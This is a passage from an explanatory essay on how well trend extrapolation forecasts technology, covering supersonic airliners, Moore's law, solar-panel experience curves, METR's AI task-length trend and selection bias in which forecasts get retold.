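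After oil prices rose in the 1970s, airlines put operating costs ahead of speed. Fuel had not been the main issue when Congress rejected the Boeing project two years before the oil crisis. Oil prices had been steady since 1947, and neither side in the debate expected them to rise so quickly. As with nuclear power, a forecast based on past growth could not account for the effect of a price that had hardly changed during that growth.

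### What engineers could build and what customers bought

Military projects showed that aircraft could fly at Mach 3, but there was no lasting demand for a large fleet of them. The Air Force planned to buy 62 B-70 bombers, which were designed to reach that speed. The Eisenhower administration cut the programme back to a prototype in 1959, partly because missiles could do the same job. A year later, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at 70,000 feet, the altitude planned for the B-70.

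Lockheed also built three prototypes of a fighter based on the same design as the SR-71. In one test, one of them flying at Mach 3.2 shot down an unmanned bomber 120 miles away. The head of the Air Defense Command wanted 93 of the fighters, and Congress repeatedly provided money. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, refused to spend it because he judged slower, cheaper fighters were enough to meet the Soviet threat. He later ordered Lockheed to scrap the tools for making the SR-71.

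Physics affected the buyers' decisions, since heat and drag made fast aircraft so expensive. But where growth would stop also depended on the price of oil, the accuracy of missiles, the public's tolerance of noise and the value of passengers' time, none of which appears in speed records.

Speed records are also a poor guide to ordinary performance because a record requires only one flight, for which a government may pay almost any price, while an airliner has to fly profitably for decades. The gap between record speeds and airliner speeds widened as speeds rose. The X-15's 1967 record was about eight times the speed of the airliners then in service, and airliners today fly no faster than those did. Most fighters have stayed below Mach 2.5, and the B-52, a subsonic bomber from the 1950s, outlasted the aircraft designed to replace it.

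## Why the end of Moore's law was called too early and too late

Moore's law began in 1965 as a ten-year forecast of how many components it would be economical to put on one computer chip. Engineers, journalists and physicists have announced its end many times since, usually too early. Others forecast much faster chips just before speeds levelled off.

### A line through five chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that holds several electronic components, such as the switches called transistors. Chips had been on sale for only a few years when *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next decade.

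In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) based his forecast on cost. Adding components to a simple chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, so beyond a certain number of components, too many chips fail and the cost per component rises again. The number with the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

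Moore's graph had five points, all for Fairchild products. More than 50 years later, a museum curator identified the devices with the help of a handwritten note. The table gives their component counts, taken from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*.

| Year | Device | Components | Exact yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
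| 1963 | Part of a shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decimal counter | 58 | 64 |

The match is very close, and it doesn't depend on counting a single transistor as the first chip, since the number also doubled about every 12 months between 1962 and 1965. Still, Moore was projecting ten years ahead from six years of one company's products. He later called the projection "a wild extrapolation". The year before he made it, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he heard a Westinghouse engineer predict 250,000 logic gates on a single silicon wafer by 1974 and thought the idea ridiculous.

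The most complex chip Moore could find in 1975 was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast. The count had doubled nine times in the decade instead of ten, as the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* points out. This was a small error for a forecast of a thousandfold increase.

The comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was. Moore had predicted the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component, but he checked his prediction against the most complex chips on sale. He reasoned that the two numbers would be close because the cost per component rises steeply once a chip exceeds the lowest-cost number. His 1975 graph also shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to what was possible.

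### The revision of 1975

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth in components per chip since 1959. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Yearly doubling over the same period comes to about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", which largely meant removing wasted space between components.

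The newest memories, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), packed their components side by side with almost no waste. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. After that, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines alone. Over the 16 years, larger chips had added about 21 percent a year and finer lines about 24 percent. Together they gave growth of about 50 percent a year (1.21 × 1.24 = 1.50), or a doubling about every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling roughly every two years by the end of the decade.

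Moore got the new rate about right but expected the slowdown too late. Intel was developing two larger CCD memories, so he thought yearly doubling would continue for about five more years. Then engineers discovered that particles from the packaging material could erase stored data, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. Intel never sold the new memories, and growth slowed immediately. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) shows that he would have forecast better by trusting his calculation over his inside knowledge.

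The two-year rate then lasted for decades. The largest commercial processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and 8 billion in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. That is an increase of 41 percent a year, or almost exactly a doubling every two years. Many people quote 18 months instead. Moore attributed that figure to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was estimating computer performance and so allowed for faster transistors as well as more of them. If the number of transistors had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the largest processor in 2015 would have had nearly 200 times as many as it did.

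### Optics, factory costs and atoms

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, a process called optical lithography. Finer lines require light of a shorter wavelength or better optical techniques. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, people declared in 1977 and again in 1986 that optical lithography was finished. The trade journalist Hardin recalls that people in the 1970s believed it could not print features smaller than 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). By the late 1990s Intel was printing features of 0.25 microns.

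Moore made a similar mistake. In 1995 he had trouble believing that conventional optics would work comfortably at 0.18 microns, and he saw no way for it to go further. He acknowledged that some people, himself included, had once said the same about one micron. Two years later he said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* that engineers had pushed optics further than he would ever have imagined. The lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that in 2015 engineers were still printing the most advanced chips with ultraviolet light, which by then they shone through water.

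Forecasters also expected the replacements for optical lithography too soon. Twenty years of research on X-ray lithography had produced no commercial chips by the mid-1990s. The industry planned to introduce extreme ultraviolet lithography as early as 2004, but it was still not ready in 2015.

The best-known argument from cost is *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry*, which the analysts Dan and Jerry Hutcheson published in Scientific American in January 1996. The magazine asked on its cover whether the end of microchip progress was in sight. The Hutchesons argued that engineers could usually solve physical problems, but at a rising price. New factories cost over $1 billion, and the cost was doubling every three years. The Hutchesons compared chips with aircraft, which improved rapidly until the Boeing 747 and Concorde and then became more varied instead of larger and faster.

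Dan Hutcheson later wrote, in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, that the article had argued that the law would continue. Readers at the time interpreted it differently. Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, took it to mean that the industry might have to "grow up". CUUG's *The End of Moore's Law*, in a computer users' newsletter, reported that all the large companies might have to share a single factory by the early 2000s. The article's wording supports both interpretations. It denied that the industry would halt suddenly, but its subtitle said that "the days of runaway growth may be numbered".

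The projected factory costs were themselves an extrapolation, and they were too high. Doubling every three years would have made factories 128 times as expensive by 2017, but Hutcheson put the actual increase at about tenfold, or a doubling about every six years. Rising costs did reduce the number of companies developing the most advanced factories, which SemiWiki puts at about 19 in 2001 and only four in 2016.

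In the 2010s, forecasters more often pointed to the limits of silicon itself. Fox News reported in 2012 that the physicist Michio Kaku had said Moore's law would collapse in about ten years. In *The Law That's Not a Law* (Courtland, 2015), Moore said he saw it "dying here in the next decade or so" because components were approaching the size of atoms. The industry's planners also expected a slowdown. The 2010 update of their roadmap projected that transistor counts would double only every three years after 2013, according to a 2012 copy of Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. Allan (2010), a presentation on the roadmap, gives a three-year cycle for the main memory in computers but a two-year cycle for flash storage. A later roadmap paper, IRDS (2016), projected that shrinking would level off around 2024.

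| Date of call | Obstacle | Expected limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Optics | No features below 1.25 microns | 0.25 microns by the late 1990s |
| 1995, Moore | Optics | Nothing finer than 0.18 microns with conventional optics | Ultraviolet light still in use for the most advanced chips in 2015 |
| 1996, the Hutchesons | Factory cost | Slower growth, with no firm date | Two-year doubling until at least 2015, but far fewer companies |
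| 2010, industry roadmap | Slower shrinking | Doubling every three years after 2013 | Every 1.9 to 2.4 years from 2015 to 2024, depending on the definition of a chip |
| 2012, Kaku | Limits of silicon | Collapse in about 2022 | Slower gains in density, but no collapse |
| 2015, Moore | Size of atoms | End by about 2025 | Slower gains in density, but counts still rising |
| 2016, industry roadmap | Limits of shrinking | Levelling off around 2024 | Roughly right for density |

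Later predictions of the end were more accurate, perhaps because there was less room left for shrinking. Other forecasts said how long the law would last at a minimum, without naming an end date. In 1987 Abraham Peled of IBM wrote that advances would continue for at least 10 or 15 years, which CUUG treated as the first warning of a slowdown. In 2002 Bass and Christensen predicted in *The Future of the Microprocessor Business* that the law would last at least another 15 years. Both forecasts were right about transistor counts.

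Moore's own predictions are harder to establish. A former Intel colleague recalls in STVP's *Betting on the Future of Moore's Law* (2024) that Moore said every year that the law would die soon. Moore told Courtland that he had never quite predicted its end. He said he could only ever see a couple of generations of chips ahead, and that the wall that seemed to lie beyond them kept receding.

### When chips stopped getting faster

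Intel's early forecasts of clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, were too low. In 1989 the company predicted 150 megahertz (million steps per second) for 1996, and the actual figure was 200. Yu (1996), of Intel, predicted 900 megahertz for 2000 and 4,000 for 2006. The forecast for 2000 was again too low, since Intel was selling a 1,500-megahertz processor by the end of that year.

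In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 gigahertz and 10 billion transistors by 2010. The speed was an ordinary extrapolation. Clock speeds rose from 200 megahertz in 1996 to 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, doubling about every 23 months, and another six years at that pace would have brought them to about 35 gigahertz. The industry's 2001 roadmap, ITRS (2001), projected about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010, which was more cautious but still far too high. In 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering, standard commercial processors had still not reached twice the 2004 speed.

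The reason was heat. For decades chipmakers had benefited from a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out in the 1970s. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in proportion. C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43 percent. Power per transistor falls to 0.7², or 0.49. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49, so a chip with twice as many transistors, each running 43 percent faster, gives off no more heat than before. This is Dennard scaling. Moore had made the same point in 1965, in a single sentence without the formula.

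It works only while the voltage keeps falling. In the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 0.1 microns, current began to leak through them even when they were switched off. Lowering the voltage further would have made them harder to switch off completely, so engineers largely stopped. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage and increase in speed leave the power per transistor unchanged while its area halves, which doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat from each square millimetre rises by 43 percent.

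People had expected leakage to become a problem, but later than it did. In 1996 CUUG thought electrons would wander between circuits at about 0.03 microns, sometime before 2020. Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's processor research, also warned about heat in 1999 with a graph comparing the heat per unit area of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. The roadmap did not include a hard limit on power in its processor forecasts until 2007.

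Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Programs that can divide their work among the cores run faster, but others gain little. Gelsinger's transistor forecast was also too high, since the largest processor had only 8 billion transistors in 2015. Still, the count had kept growing for a decade after clock speeds stalled.

### Is Moore's law over?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called Moore's law dead. The same month Gelsinger, by then chief executive of Intel, called it "alive and well". They were talking about different quantities. Huang was defending the prices of new graphics chips, and meant that customers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. Gelsinger expected the number of transistors in one package, which can contain several chips, to grow from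 about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030, a doubling only every 2.4 years.

People have used the term "Moore's law" to mean many things. Moore joked in 1995 that it had come to mean almost anything in the industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how people extended it from manufacturing costs to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Intel's *Press Kit* includes both transistor count and cost in its definition, a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

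The number of **transistors per chip** is still growing quickly, but the rate depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024 and sold widely in 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. From 8 billion in 2015, the count doubled every 1.9 years, or every 2.4 years if each piece counts as a separate chip. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors that takes up almost an entire wafer. Including it would make the count appear to have doubled every year.

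Growth in **density**, the number of transistors in a given area, has slowed much more. In the decade before 2015, the area per transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year, so density doubled every 2.4 years. TSMC, the largest manufacturer of advanced chips, began mass-producing its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025 and advertises a density only about 15 percent higher than that of the previous generation. The names of generations no longer describe real dimensions. On "5-nanometre" chips, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart. Stacking can raise the number of components without shrinking them, as in the 48-layer flash memory Samsung announced in 2016.

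**Cost per transistor** is the closest to what Moore originally wrote about, and the hardest to measure, because chipmakers rarely publish their costs. Mack estimated in 2015 that the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon had been rising by 10 percent a year. The area per transistor was shrinking by 25 percent a year, so transistors were still getting about 17 percent cheaper annually (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). He suspected that this decline might stop in 2015. If a new generation is only 15 percent denser, a 15 percent increase in the price per wafer cancels the saving. A typical chipmaking machine cost $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968, and the latest lithography machine reportedly costs $275 million.

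Clock speed stopped following the old trend in about 2004. Desktop processors sold in 2025 reach roughly 6 gigahertz in short bursts, around 1.6 times the clock speed of processors in 2004.

How much performance has improved depends on the task. A program that can use only one core has gained far less since 2004 than one that can use thousands. In January 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's AI systems were improving much faster than Moore's law. This is compatible with his calling the law dead, because much of the improvement came from new designs, better software and connecting many chips together.

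### Why obstacles rarely set the date

Most of the early calls identified a real obstacle, but predicting an end date from it also meant assuming that nobody would find a way round it. In Silicon Valley Watcher's *Veteran chip industry analyst Dan Hutcheson looks ahead*, Hutcheson said that science can always show what is impossible with current methods, but not who will have the next good idea. Chip companies employed thousands of engineers to find those ideas, and the first company to succeed could expect large profits. A widely known obstacle therefore attracted the money and people needed to overcome it.

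From 1992 the American industry association coordinated this work through a roadmap of requirements and possible solutions for the next 15 years. Suppliers could then develop machines and materials before chipmakers needed them. By 2001 the roadmap had become international, with more than 800 contributors. In a talk on that edition, Kahng (2002) listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. A figure in it could be an estimate of what would happen or a target that companies had to meet to keep up.

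This supports the common view that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling forecast, one that leads people to make it true. If every company expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years, each has to plan to do the same. Moore agreed that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Bits&Chips, and his friend Carver Mead, who named the law, thought it was really about people's belief in the future.

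However, belief in the forecast can't explain the first decade. Mead coined the name only in about 1975, and even then Moore doubted that anyone was planning a business around it. Moore also showed in 1995 that line widths had shrunk along almost the same exponential curve for 35 years, and the roadmap had existed for only the last three.

Ordinary competition may explain much of the later regularity. In the late 1970s American companies ran into delays with a new generation of 64-kilobit memory chips. Earlier, such delays would probably have made the whole generation late. But Japanese companies, with government support for their research, brought their versions to market almost two years before most American ones. Any company that fell behind the usual pace now risked losing its customers, whether or not its managers had heard of Moore's law.

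Clock speed is a useful test of the self-fulfilling account. It was in the same roadmap, and companies competed fiercely over it, yet it stopped rising because nobody found an affordable way to remove the heat. Shared targets can help an industry keep up a pace only if that pace is technically possible.

A more sceptical explanation is that Moore's law looks accurate because people kept changing it. In 1965 the law referred to the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. By 1975 it referred to the most complex chips, by the early 1980s to memory chips, and later also to the transistor counts and speeds of processors. A study of memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s found that density doubled every 26 months, and people called that Moore's law too. If the definition and the doubling time can both change, almost any steady growth will fit the law.

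This objection is strong against treating the law as a single forecast with a 50-year record. It is weaker against the 1975 revision, because Moore published the new rate before growth slowed, and processor transistor counts then followed it for four decades. The type of chip in this series also changes, from one designed for calculators to a graphics processor. But halving the last figure would lower the growth rate over the 44 years only from 41 to 39 percent a year.

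## Short series that forecast well and the selection of cautionary tales

Moore based his 1965 forecast on five chips from one company, and after ten years it was wrong by only a factor of two. Anyone who distrusted all short series would have dismissed it. Forecasters have also used short records to predict well the cost of solar panels and many other products. In the past two years, they have done the same for the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

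### Solar power and the experience curve

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in aircraft manufacturing. Each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the cost of building one fell by about the same percentage. This is now called Wright's law, and its graph is an experience curve. The formula is

c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

where x is the cumulative number of units produced, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling makes the product about 20 percent cheaper, and after ten doublings it costs about 11 percent of what it did at the start.

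The formula contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants the cost in a particular year also has to forecast output. If output grows exponentially, the cost falls exponentially. For example, if output doubles every 2.2 years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 10 percent a year.

Solar panels have followed roughly this path. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 on, the price fell by about 10 percent a year.

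The earliest prices did not predict this later pace well. The same figures imply that prices fell about 17 percent a year between 1956 and 1980, when the market was tiny. Extending that rate from 1980 would have given a price well under 10 cents in 2013. As with nuclear capacity, growth was fastest at the start, when it began from almost nothing.

The International Energy Agency made the opposite mistake with solar power. For years, the main scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly installations staying close to their level at the time, although installations had been rising quickly. The 2010 edition projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world had that much by early 2015, and roughly 2,000 gigawatts by 2024.

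The agency based these scenarios on government policies and did not present them as predictions. The nuclear planners of the 1970s also relied on what governments said they would do, and their figures were far too high. Replacing extrapolation with official plans therefore doesn't remove the error.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

Solar power could be a lucky example, so researchers have tested simple extrapolation on large collections of price records. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several formulas on 62 technologies, including Wright's law and a generalized Moore's law in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law forecast best, Moore's law was close behind, and errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the 2013 paper's conclusion that "technological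 progress is forecastable".

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount. This would be expected if output mostly grew exponentially, because forecasts based on years and forecasts based on units produced would then be nearly the same.

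Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Every shock is permanent, so if a factory fire raises the cost this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level. Fitting a straight line to y instead assumes that the cost will return to the line.

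To make a forecast, one takes the latest value of y and adds the average past change for each year ahead. This can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will accumulate, and the average past change is only an estimate of μ. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error combines the two:

E² = K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The horizon is τ years, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, μ. In the last bracket, τ accounts for new shocks and τ²/m for error in the estimated drift. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate, and it matters only when m is small.

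In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was typically about 0.1 for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year. With that value, the formula gives the typical errors in the table. An error of 1.5 means the actual cost could easily be 1.5 times the forecast, or the forecast divided by 1.5.

| Horizon | Error with 5 past changes | Error with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.17 | 1.11 |
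| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| 10 years | 2.17 | 1.51 |
| 20 years | 4.11 | 1.95 |

If the product costs $1 today, the central forecast for ten years ahead is about 37 cents. With 20 past changes, the typical range is 24 to 55 cents, and with five it is 17 to 80 cents. Even the short record is good evidence that the price will fall, but it gives only a rough idea of how far. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record (τ > m), uncertainty about the drift adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

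Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates with only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, each from just five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, after they adjusted the formula for the tendency of good years to follow good years, which makes errors somewhat larger. Some of the records included sudden changes of trend, but they found that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

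They then used the method to forecast solar module prices. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that a module would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The price has since fallen well below its 2013 level.

The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies with hindsight. They began with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, which excluded nuclear electricity, crude oil and 11 others. A forecaster halfway through one of these records could not have known whether the cost would keep falling. The results therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and they leave out some cases in which early improvement stopped or reversed. Farmer and Lafond also used the records that happened to be available, and many of the chemical prices came from a single book published in 1972.

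Costs may also be easier to extrapolate than the quantities in most of the failed forecasts. A population or an epidemic can double only a few more times before it reaches a limit, whereas a price can halve many times before it reaches the cost of the raw materials. But a forecaster can be right about cost and still be wrong about sales. Boeing could have accurately estimated the cost of building a supersonic airliner without knowing how many airlines wanted one.

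### Scoring whole lists of predictions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked experts to score the entire list. The experts judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, compared with about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. Costs had fallen most steadily in these fields, so the difference is some evidence that extrapolation works where a strong trend already exists. But most of Kahn and Wiener's predictions did not extrapolate a curve, and the experts had to interpret vague wording.

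Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) collected forecasts from many sources for *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Only two of the nine forecast characteristics they examined, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, including trend extrapolation, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late, although the best-known stories are mostly about people who expected too much.

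### The length of tasks AI models can complete

The evaluation group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It determines each task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it and recording how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. This is different from the horizon of a forecast and from the time the model itself spends on a task, which is usually much shorter.

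Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to nearly two hours for o3 (April 2025). The study covered 12 models and 170 tasks, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued and also held for real software work, AI systems would be able to do many tasks that take a person a month within five years. They noted that growth might already have sped up in 2024.

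The forecast was too low. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, doubling every seven months gives about 5 hours for February 2026 and about 12 hours for November. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. That is more than three times the November forecast.

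Other estimates also show the doubling time getting shorter. Those in the table come from Kwa and colleagues, Faisal, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | About 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
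| 2023 to January 2026, old tasks | 165 days | METR |
| 2023 to January 2026, new tasks | 131 days | METR |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | Faisal |

People who work closely with these measurements also underestimated growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours and a 20 percent chance of a result above 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised this because growth might have sped up. By March she considered the prediction much too conservative. If the November figure is right, the result was at about the top of her range with a month left.

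Forecasts of a slowdown have done no better. The logistic curve that the Wharton team fitted in early 2026 put the bend at about that time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from the same year, estimated growth at tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Faisal reports for November, so the slowdown had not come by then. METR does not fit a logistic curve because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the data show no sign of slowing.

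Changing conditions can speed up a trend as well as slow it down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, including METR's. Two separate trends described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A line fitted only to the earlier models could not have predicted this change.

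#### How solid are the measurements?

The growth rate is more certain than the estimate for any one model. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Tasks added since include much longer ones, but most of the human completion times for the added tasks are estimates.

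*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the individual lengths by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubles every length leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to faster workers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

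Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models and 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models had improved at a constant pace, the trend should have slowed once they passed 30 minutes, but it sped up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

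The choice of models can also affect the fitted line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving out any model that scores above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable measurements, but it removes the best results while keeping weaker ones from the same months, which makes growth look slower than it is.

Another objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the derived estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check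 the result.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use METR's trend to forecast what AI will do in offices. It doesn't show that the 2025 extrapolation failed, because that extrapolation was about performance on METR's kind of task, which grew faster than forecast. The prediction about month-long tasks depended on the results carrying over to real software work, and it is not yet known whether they do.

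### Which forecasts people retell

People retell failed forecasts because they are striking. Many newspapers will print a story about a formula that predicted an infinite world population on Friday the 13th. A nuclear industry forecast from 2000 came within 1 percent of the world's nuclear capacity 20 years later, but hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of it.

This habit can make a reliable method look hopeless. Suppose that 100 people make forecasts, and 80 succeed while 20 fail. Writers tell the story of each success once and of each failure ten times. Readers then come across 80 stories of success and 200 of failure, so 71 percent of the stories they hear are about failures (200 out of 280), although only 20 percent of the forecasts failed. In general,

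share of stories about failures = f·r / (f·r + 1 − f)

where f is the share of forecasts that fail and r is how many times likelier a failure is to be retold. This is a form of selection bias, which arises when the way examples are chosen depends on the thing being measured.

The formula also shows that the same mix of stories can come from a failure rate f of 71 percent if r is 1, 20 percent if r is 10, or about 2.4 percent if r is 100. Nobody can therefore estimate f from the stories unless someone has measured r separately.

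Successful forecasts are also selected. Many people know Moore's graph because he went on to found Intel, and Hubbert's because American oil production peaked in 1970, as he had said it might. METR's graph may be another example, since researchers have plotted progress on many AI tests, and a graph that flattened soon after publication would probably not have become so famous.

Extrapolation looks better than it is when writers select famous successes and worse when they select striking failures, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Writers are least likely to mention forecasts that were moderately wrong, though these may well be the most common kind.

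### What a failure rate would require

To estimate how often extrapolations fail, someone would have to collect forecasts before their outcomes are known. The collection would need to include every forecast from a defined source, such as all those an agency publishes in a decade, or a random sample of them. Each forecast would need a quantity, a date and preferably a range.

The scoring rule also has to be fixed in advance, because someone who chooses it after seeing the results can get nearly any hit rate. Moore's 1965 forecast, for example, counts as a hit if the rule allows a threefold error and as a miss if it allows only 20 percent.

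The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 16 out of 20 independent forecasts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. But forecasts are rarely independent. Dozens of nuclear forecasts from the early 1970s all missed the same fall in electricity demand, so they provide little more evidence than one forecast would.

The existing studies meet some of these requirements. Kahn and Wiener fixed their list in 1967, but the experts who scored it knew how things had turned out. Hindcasting applies one rule to every date, so nobody can leave out the inaccurate forecasts, but someone still has to choose the price records. The IAEA has published nuclear projections regularly for decades, whether or not the earlier ones were accurate, so they give a fair picture of its record on nuclear power, but not of extrapolation in general. Cotra's prediction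 had a date, a quantity and a range before the outcome was known, and many more like it would make a good sample.

The well-known failures, from Pearl and Reed's population ceiling to IHME's bell curve, fall far short of these requirements. People wrote about them in detail largely because they went wrong or influenced policy. Counting them therefore doesn't measure the share of extrapolations that fail, and adding more famous cases would not help.

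Cautionary tales alone cannot show which features make a forecast more likely to fail. Bregman and Langmuir's AIDS forecast failed, and they had only six yearly case counts. But Moore forecast well from five data points, and Kwa and colleagues did so from 12 models. Finding out how much a short record matters requires comparing short and long records among successes as well as failures, as Farmer and Lafond's formula does for costs.

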